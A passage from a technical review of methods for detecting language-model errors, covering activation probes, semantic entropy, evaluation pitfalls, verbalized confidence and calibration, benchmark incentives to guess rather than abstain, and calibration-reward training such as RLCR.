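The comparison favours the probes in several ways. They were trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers, while semantic entropy used no labels. They were also tested on answers that people had written, and Cho and colleagues leave open whether the method works on a model's own free text. TruthfulQA is also an extreme case, because it was built from questions that people often get wrong. On three more ordinary datasets, P(True) scored between 0.93 and 0.95 with Qwen2-7B, about the same as the distance rule.

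The probes also had trouble with unfamiliar questions. After training only on TruthfulQA, their scores averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models tuned to follow instructions, but raised it much less for the GPT-2 models. On HaluEval, a question-and-answer dataset with a different format, probes trained on TruthfulQA ranked answers backwards, with scores as low as 0.18.

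Cho and colleagues checked that their probes were detecting more than surface features. A probe that used only the length of the answer scored 0.54, barely above chance, and the full probe still worked on paraphrases it had not seen. They also changed the activations while Qwen2-7B was writing its own answers. Pushing them towards "correct" lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The direction therefore influences what the model writes, although the effect is small.

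In the study's models with at least a billion parameters, the best layer for detecting errors was between 46% and 75% of the way through the network. The activation classifier in OATML's 2024 comparison used the final layer, so its score of 0.687 probably understates what a probe could have achieved.

### How an evaluation can flatter a method

Every AUROC in these studies depends on labels that mark each answer right or wrong. With thousands of free-text answers, researchers usually use software to label them. One common method computes an F1 score from the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer and the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer. The method labels the answer right if the score is above 0.5.

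Scoring by word overlap can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the reference is "1998", the answer "BSkyB's digital service was launched in 1998" has an F1 score of 0.25, so the software marks it wrong. If the reference is "15 December 2022", the answer "15 December 2021" scores 0.67 and passes. OATML used word overlap only for short answers. For full sentences, it asked GPT-4 whether the answer meant the same as the reference, and checked a sample of the verdicts against human judgement.

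Labelling errors distort an evaluation most when they correlate with the uncertainty score. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, all of them right, and the labelling software wrongly marks 10 of the long ones as errors. A detector that flags long answers would have an AUROC of 0.78, even though there were no errors to detect. Labelling errors like these are especially likely to inflate the AUROC of scores that use an answer's total probability without adjusting for its length.

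Cho and colleagues cite *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli et al., 2025) as evidence that the choice of judge substantially changes a detector's measured performance. According to its subtitle, the cause is spurious interactions with response length. Pawar and colleagues may have found such an effect in their own results on SQuAD, where response length was one of the best predictors of error. They warned that this may reflect the task's format, since the expected answers are very short.

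Reference answers can also be too narrow. One AmbigQA question is how many jurors there are in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers are 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. If the reference were only 12, a model that sometimes answered 6 and sometimes 12 would have high entropy, and its answers of 6 would be counted as errors. Semantic entropy would then be credited with detecting mistakes the model had not made. In the BSkyB example, by contrast, the narrow comparison made a right answer look doubtful.

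The choice of questions matters at least as much as the labels. OATML left out the SQuAD passages, so models had to answer from memory, and a model with gaps in its memory tends to guess. Pawar and colleagues supplied the passages, and semantic entropy scored 0.48 with GPT-5.4. They also used a much newer model and a different clustering method, so the passages can't explain the whole difference. But a model that misreads a passage may well misread it the same way every time, and systems that look up documents before answering are closer to Pawar and colleagues' setup. TruthfulQA and the financial summaries bias the result against semantic entropy, since both contain questions chosen or written to produce particular mistakes.

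A system with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold a business would use. If staff can check only a few false alarms per hundred correct answers, the system needs to find as many errors as possible within that limit. Pawar and colleagues measured how many errors were found at limits between 1% and 15%. Raising the limit from 5% to 15% caught many more errors on some datasets, such as the finance questions, but made little difference on the financial summaries.

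### A comparison across tasks

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenHalDet* that developers of new detectors have used different models, prompts and datasets, which makes their results hard to compare. Their benchmark tries to remove some of these differences by running 16 detection methods on 17 datasets with the same answers and labels. The main results cover Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Methods that need repeated sampling all use the same five answers, sampled at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini labels each main answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the benchmark excludes the abstentions.

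The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for semantic entropy and three alternatives. Lexical similarity measures how many words the sampled answers have in common. Perplexity uses the token probabilities of a single answer. SAPLMA is a probe trained on labelled answers.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Lexical similarity | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
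| Answers based on retrieved documents | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Summarization | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Science problems | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Writing code | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Multilingual reading questions | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66 across four models. Perplexity, lexical similarity and length-normalized entropy over wordings all beat it on every model. The result for length-normalized entropy reverses OATML's main finding, because that measure is essentially the naive entropy that semantic entropy had beaten by a tenth in 2024.

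The smaller number of samples probably doesn't explain this. OATML considers five samples enough, and Ciosek and colleagues measured 0.73 with five samples for Llama 2 on TriviaQA. The type of question is a more likely reason. Of the eight datasets in this group, two are multiple choice, four supply text to answer from, and one is TruthfulQA. Only the eighth, TriviaQA, closely resembles the datasets in the 2024 experiment.

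In mathematics, the clustering step may be at fault. Two worked solutions can reach the same answer by different steps, and an entailment model may classify them as different in meaning. If nearly every solution gets its own cluster, nearly every problem gets the same entropy, and the score doesn't help identify wrong answers. OATML avoided this in 2024 by asking for the answer to each arithmetic problem in one sentence.

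OATML's expectation about self-assessment was more accurate. Asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.73 on question answering, well above semantic entropy, although these models are far from the most capable available.

The gap was widest on agentic tasks, where a model has to call software tools correctly. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.60 on these, perplexity 0.83 and SAPLMA 0.93. Summarization was hard for every method, and no score on any of the four models reached 0.70. A version of SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether other samples contradict the main answer, came closest, at just under 0.70.

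None of the benchmark's more than 500 average scores is below 0.50, the level of chance, although dozens are within a few points of it and detectors in other studies often do worse than chance. Li and colleagues may have reversed any score that ranked answers backwards, which would make the weakest methods look better than they are. For Qwen3-8B, perplexity and length-normalized entropy have identical averages in four of the eight groups of tasks, which could be a copying error. Neither problem would explain why semantic entropy did worse than simpler scores on question answering.

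### Are confabulations still a large share of errors?

OATML expected confabulations to persist as models improved, because there would always be situations that people can't reliably supervise. The 2024 experiment is evidence that confabulations were common in models of that time, at least when the models had to answer from memory. The evidence for newer models is mixed. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, the share of wrong answers whose samples had more than one meaning ranged from 61% on AmbigQA to 1% on the financial summaries. The 61% includes disagreement caused by ambiguous questions, and the 1% comes from a dataset full of traps and a form of clustering that can miss small contradictions.

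Ma and colleagues found that 14% of unanimous answers on TriviaQA were wrong, but this doesn't show what share of wrong answers were unanimous. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 600 of them unanimously, and gets 84 of those 600 wrong. Those 84 would be about 30% of its errors if it also got 200 of the other 400 questions wrong, but about 68% if it got only 40 of them wrong.

Confabulations may come to make up a smaller share of errors, because larger models know more facts and many products now let a model look up what it doesn't know. Both changes should remove some of the questions on which a model would otherwise guess. Misread documents and learned misconceptions would then make up more of the errors that remain. The studies by Pawar, Li and Cho and their colleagues were not designed to test this prediction, since none of them sorts errors by cause.

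A direct test would take questions that people really ask, sample a current model many times on each, and have people check both the labels and the clusters. It would also need to examine why the answers vary or agree. A model that knows the method may still give different answers because it made a slip in a long calculation. Ten identical wrong answers could come from a misconception, a misread document or a deliberate lie, and their entropy would be zero in all three cases.

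## Asking a model how confident it is

Repeated sampling can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. Asking the model how likely its answer is to be right might, because a model can repeat a claim and still give it a low probability when asked to judge it. Asking also takes little extra compute because, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, a model can state its confidence in the same response as its answer.

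### Three ways to ask

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013 (the answer is Idaho). There are three ways to get the model's confidence on this question.

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is an estimate made before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer to the model and trained it on questions the model had got right or wrong. Their largest model gave the rodeo question a P(IK) of 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although they had trained it only on questions without accompanying text.

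P(True) concerns one particular answer. Suppose the model answers "Wyoming". A new prompt repeats the question, shows "Wyoming" as the proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". Some probability usually goes to other tokens, so *EpiCaR* (2026), which asks a yes/no question instead, rescales the result:

c = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

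If the model gives "yes" 0.24 and "no" 0.56, c is 0.30.

Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase in the model's own text that expresses how confident it is in its answer. For example, a model prompted for an answer and a probability might write "Wyoming, 70%". The prompt can also offer a list of phrases to choose from. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a list of ten, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

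The figures for "Wyoming" are invented, but the three methods can disagree on real questions too. They also need different kinds of access. P(IK) requires training the model, P(True) requires token probabilities (or many repeated true/false answers), and verbalized confidence requires only the model's text output. The names can mislead, since *EpiCaR* calls its yes/no probability "verbalized confidence" even though the model never writes the number.

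### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

In 2022 Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic examples to state its confidence in its answers. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's mistakes in it differ from people's, so the model couldn't do well by imitating how people express confidence. To set the target confidence for each example, they divided addition and subtraction problems into types by difficulty, gave GPT-3 100 problems of each type, and used its accuracy on that type. Problems like 877 + 47, for example, had a target of 59%. They acknowledged that an easy problem of a generally hard type could get too low a target.

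"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" also tested the model on two other sets of problems. Multiply-divide was harder than the training set, and Multi-answer had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training problems and 65% on Multi-answer, so a well-calibrated model had to be much more confident on Multi-answer.

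One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

B = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A right answer given with 70% confidence adds 0.09 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.49. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100, and lower scores are better.

| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
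|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens, no training | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 34.1 | 15.3 |

Stated confidence was clearly best on Multi-answer, although it was still too low. Token probabilities measure confidence poorly there because the model divides its probability among several right answers. On Multiply-divide, stated confidence did no better than giving every answer the same confidence, and both methods based on token probabilities beat it.

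GPT-3 might have learned only that problems with bigger numbers are harder. To test this, Lin and colleagues predicted confidence from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. These simple features scored 29.7 on Multi-answer and 17.7 on Multiply-divide, compared with 29.0 and 12.7 for stated confidence. They therefore explain most of the result on Multi-answer but less on Multiply-divide. The scores for stated confidence here also differ from those in the table, so small gaps between methods mean little.

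Giving GPT-3 fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning it. Lin and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that the model already represented something about its own uncertainty and only had to learn to express it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the effect of calibration training.

### P(True) and P(IK) in Anthropic's 2022 models

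Kadavath and colleagues studied four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, calibration generally improved with size, and the largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. The results depended heavily on the question format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because the models tended not to choose it.

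The models were worse at judging answers they had written themselves. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty worked examples made it reasonably well calibrated but helped less with separating right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably with short answers and less with long ones. The best version of P(True) therefore also needs repeated sampling, so it saves less computation compared with semantic entropy.

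To train P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the target was two thirds. They trained one version on trivia alone and another on four tasks, then measured how well each separated questions the model usually got right from the rest. The table gives the AUROC for the 52-billion-parameter model. Neither version was trained on the word problems.

| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
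|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The version trained on trivia kept some of its ranking ability on other tasks, but its calibration transferred poorly. On story completion, for instance, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything.

P(IK) may also depend more on how hard a question is in general than on what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, that had the same design but different training text. On questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. The model that answered correctly had the higher average in both cases, but only by five to seven points.

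A high P(IK) doesn't always indicate knowledge, either. Owain Evans suggested the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. Since 74 of those numbers are composite, the correct P(IK) for a model that picked at random would be 74%.

### What preference training changed

These experiments mostly used models trained only to predict text. Chatbot developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This training creates an incentive to exaggerate token probabilities.

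Suppose a model's evidence gives a 70% chance that Australia's capital is Canberra and a 30% chance that it is Sydney. When the goal is to predict text, the model does best by assigning those probabilities to the two answers. But if training rewards right answers, sampling in those proportions earns the reward 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while always answering Canberra earns it 70% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of Canberra towards 100%, although the evidence hasn't changed.

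OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known by showing that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training, though its accuracy on multiple-choice exams was about the same. OpenAI's announcement of the model also reported a large improvement on TruthfulQA after post-training. The same training can therefore make a model more truthful while making its probabilities less reliable.

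*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found the same general loss of calibration in the chat version of Llama 2 70B compared with the base version. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen it in Anthropic's models, where raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it on three tests, but this fix requires access to the model's probabilities. A newer chatbot can still be better calibrated than its predecessor. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on medical licensing questions, GPT-4's answers were right 93% of the time when it gave them about 96% probability, while GPT-3.5's answers were right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

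Later work supports the explanation based on training objectives. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration over the meanings of answers and compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than a third that was also trained with direct preference optimization, another way of training on preferences. Only the third version was trained with an objective that isn't a proper scoring rule.

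Much of the miscalibration is general overconfidence, which developers can correct. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), recalibrating OpenAI's GPT-4o with the help of a small pretrained model reduced its calibration error from 21.2 points to 7.0.

### Stated confidence in the chatbots of 2023

If preference training distorts token probabilities, the confidence scores a chatbot writes in its answer might be more reliable than those probabilities. Tian and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B, without fine-tuning them. The table gives GPT-4's expected calibration error in percentage points.

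| Source of GPT-4's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers that agree | 7.8 | 21.9 | 44.5 |
| One guess with a stated probability | 2.4 | 20.1 | 35.0 |
| Four guesses, each with a stated probability | 4.1 | 5.6 | 19.8 |

Asking the model for four guesses made it consider alternatives, and the researchers used the guess with the highest probability. This method helped most on the harder datasets. Reasoning step by step did not improve calibration. The results were weaker for other models. On the science questions, Claude 1's stated confidence was off by 26.5 points when it gave one guess, while confidence based on agreement among samples was off by 21.6.

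Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, after testing five models on eight datasets covering arithmetic, common sense, law, ethics and other subjects. They found that most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and suggest that the models may be imitating how people talk about confidence. With a simple prompt, the average calibration error ranged from 52 percentage points for GPT-3 to 18 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also had the best average AUROC, at only 0.63.

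### Ten answers, two kinds of success

These studies emphasise different measures, and a model can do well on one while failing on another. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get eight right. Model A states 80% confidence in every answer. Model B states 70% in each right answer and 60% in each wrong one.

| | Eight right answers | Two wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
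|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 36 points | 1.0 | 0.144 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the two errors, because any threshold sends either all ten answers to a person or none. Model B is badly calibrated, with confidence too low for the right answers and too high for the wrong ones, but a threshold of 65% picks out exactly the two errors. B has a slightly better Brier score because the score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

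Xiong and colleagues found a real case very close to model A. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of a set of grade-school math problems and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 6.4 points, but its stated confidence could not be used to tell which solutions were wrong.

### Why the 2023 studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence was better than the alternative, while Xiong and colleagues wanted to know if it was good enough to rely on. On TruthfulQA, for example, GPT-4's single stated probability did better than agreement among samples but was still off by 35 points.

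The prompt explains another part of the difference. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses, as Tian and colleagues had done, its calibration error averaged 17.8 points across five datasets, compared with 25.0 when it reasoned step by step and stated one confidence. Sampling five answers gave about the same calibration error, 18.7, but was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.65.

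Agreement among sampled answers seems to be more informative in arithmetic than on questions about common myths. For the commercial models, the "conditional probabilities" in the study by Tian and colleagues measured agreement among short sampled answers, because the companies didn't provide token probabilities. A model that has learned a myth will often repeat it in short answers. In arithmetic, separate attempts at a calculation can go wrong in different ways, so disagreement is a better sign of error. On the grade-school problems, agreement among GPT-3.5's samples had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.55 for the confidence the model stated after step-by-step reasoning.

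A model's accuracy also affects how overconfident it appears. With the simple prompt, GPT-3.5's calibration error on the same problems was 66 points. Asking it to reason step by step cut the error to 10 points because its accuracy rose while its confidence stayed high. But its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55, so the lower calibration error did not mean that it had become better at recognising its mistakes.

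The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is accuracy averaged over different cut-offs for declining answers, much like the measure OATML used. It isn't comparable with AUROC, because it rises when a model simply gets more questions right. On TriviaQA, sampled agreement scored slightly higher on this measure than GPT-4's stated confidence (0.950 to 0.937), even though the stated confidence was better calibrated.

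*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the way researchers measure confidence can change whether stated confidence or token probability looks better, even when the answers are identical. A claim that one is better than the other is therefore only meaningful if it specifies the prompt, the task and the measure.

The TruthfulQA results are the most relevant to the errors that semantic entropy misses. GPT-4 expressed markedly lower confidence there than on ordinary factual questions, and its stated confidence scored 0.62 on Tian and colleagues' accuracy measure, compared with 0.46 for sampled agreement. Asking a model how confident it is can therefore expose some errors that it makes consistently. But GPT-4 may have been less confident partly because it recognised the style of a trick question, and its large calibration error suggests that it still stated many misconceptions with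 high confidence.

### Recent frontier models

Models from 2023 are a poor guide to current ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest from early 2026. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions of four kinds: physical puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability.

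Guessing among four options with 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Most of Flash-Lite's stated confidences were either near 25% or above 80%, while Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was, if anything, too cautious.

Part of a good Brier score comes from accuracy alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so stating 82.7% every time would have scored 0.143 (0.827 × 0.173). Its actual score of 0.103 shows that its confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But the benchmark makes this fairly easy, because a model can do well by noticing that a question is about a kiosk in Madrid rather than arithmetic. It is harder to tell which of a hundred similar legal answers is wrong.

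The evidence has other limits. The human comparison used a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, and scored 0.105. The benchmark counts a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. Many refusals were over copyright, on questions about books, so some models got a safe score on hard questions for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. On the supposedly unknowable questions, the better models stated about 25% confidence but guessed right much more often, which suggests that the answer options contained clues.

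Small models still do badly when simply asked to state their confidence as a percentage. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence in more than 90% of their answers. The paper also cites earlier work in which its author judged the stated confidence of seven frontier models invalid as a signal. That judgment is hard to reconcile with the best results on *ConfidenceBench*, although different prompts and questions may explain much of the gap.

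### Reasoning models and agreement with internal confidence

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Within the GPT-5 family, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but did not improve further at high effort, where it was 0.121.

Reasoning also changes what a confidence estimate refers to. *CALIBER* (2026) asks for one estimate before the model reasons and another afterwards. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, which resembles P(IK). Afterwards it can judge a particular answer, as with P(True). The two estimates can reasonably differ. A model might give itself a 30% chance of solving a hard equation, then find a solution, check it by substitution and state 95% confidence in that solution.

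Step-by-step reasoning can also disrupt calibration based on samples. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* both predicted and found this effect. It proposes that a base model's sampled answers are calibrated when the model can anticipate their distribution before it starts writing. The model often can for a short factual question, but not for a problem whose answer depends on a long calculation.

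A model's stated confidence can match its overall accuracy, as model A's does, even if its sampled answers agree on some questions and differ on others. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies such mismatches by comparing the confidence a reasoning model expresses with estimates from its token probabilities and from sampling at up to 20 steps of its reasoning.

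Other recent evidence suggests that the mismatch can be large. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that the entropy of token probabilities from a single answer separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does. It also cites a 2026 study by Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's activations represent the likelihood of being right and the confidence it will state along unrelated directions. A model could therefore have useful information about its own errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, even if it doesn't intend to mislead.

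## Training models to state calibrated confidence or abstain

Developers could in principle train a model to express what it has learned about its own errors, or to decline a question it is likely to get wrong. Most of the tests they use to compare models discourage this by rewarding guessing.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It can expect to get 68 right if it guesses, but only 60 if it says "I don't know" instead. A test that counts only right answers therefore scores guessing higher, although the model can expect to make 32 errors by guessing and none by abstaining.

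Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations survive the later stages of training because benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They therefore doubt that adding separate hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks favour guessing.

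*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so ranking the models by accuracy alone favors o4-mini.

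### The threshold rule

The 2025 paper proposes penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence target. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

E = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when E is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this condition into p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t.

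With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so abstaining is better. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would move the break-even point to two thirds.) Under the same rule, the guesser in the first example would score 68 − 96 = −28, while the cautious model would still score 60. Ordinary grading sets t = 0, which makes a guess worthwhile if it has any chance of being right.

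Some school exams and hallucination tests already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty stated in the instructions and used in established benchmarks, including programming tests. If the penalty is hidden, which model does best depends on the penalty, because some penalties favour answering more often and others favour abstaining. If it is stated, one model can do best under all penalties by adjusting how often it abstains. An auditor can check whether a model does this by comparing its error rates at several penalties, without asking it for a probability.

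The 2026 paper tested this on SimpleQA with four frontier models. It also tested a simple way of reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. This resembles semantic entropy with only two samples. Each cell in the table gives the score without the consistency check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a penalty of 1, not stated | Score with a penalty of 1, stated |
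|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that included a penalty, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty also helped without the check, which suggests that the models can adjust their caution to some extent. But stating the penalty is of limited use when a model overestimates its chance of being right. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than never answering.

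This experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage developers from adopting a fix. It doesn't show how much those scores contributed to hallucination in current models, because nobody trained comparable models under different grading rules. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a developer still has to decide how cautious a model should be when the prompt gives no guidance. That decision depends on the stakes, since an invented load limit for an elevator matters more than an invented meaning for an acronym. *I-CALM* (2026) also studies incentives to abstain.

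### Why pretraining produces errors

Grading can explain why errors persist. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors originate in learning to predict text, which produces them even if the training text contains none.

Their proof connects writing valid statements with recognising them. Take a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. A language model can serve as a classifier for this test by labelling a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is:

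error rate of the model's text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

The classifier can fail in two ways. It can accept an erroneous statement whose probability under the model is above the cut-off of 1/|E|. Each such error adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, but the model generates it with at least twice that probability. The classifier can also reject a valid statement whose probability is below the cut-off. A calibrated model must give the statements below the cut-off about as much total probability as they have in real text. Valid statements can account for only a little of this total, since each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

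Birthdays are arbitrary facts, in that nothing about a person's name reveals the date. Under simplifying assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once to estimate how much remained unseen.

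The full theorem subtracts several corrections, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate in this case is only about 8%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. It rises to about 18% with 100 million examples.

Many errors of this kind are confabulations. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Other errors have a different cause. The same model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because language models process tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

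A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes up an answer, so the theorem doesn't show that hallucinations are inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, makes the same point about models that abstain. The lookup program has a large δ, so it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. But δ concerns the probabilities of whole texts, and a model can have a large δ while stating its confidence accurately.

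The link to facts seen once also has exceptions. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks represent such references poorly, which is plausible but a separate explanation. Their framework also counts any response containing a falsehood as one error, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as an entirely invented one.

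### Why honest confidence earns the best score

A rule for abstaining needs only a yes-or-no decision. Training can also reward the stated probability itself, if the reward is a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q = p, and the stated confidence does not affect the second. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, the average would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training would encourage the model to overstate its confidence.

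Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built this into the training of reasoning models. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence receives a reward of −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence receives −0.01. With the Brier term alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Adding c fixes this by rewarding right answers. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

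The logarithmic score is also proper but doesn't work in this formula, because its penalties have no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn zero.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several passages. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The main baseline received the same kind of training, but with a reward only for correctness. The table also includes this baseline with a separate classifier trained to predict whether its answers were right. Calibration errors are in percentage points, and the last three columns are averages over six datasets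 that the model had not trained on.

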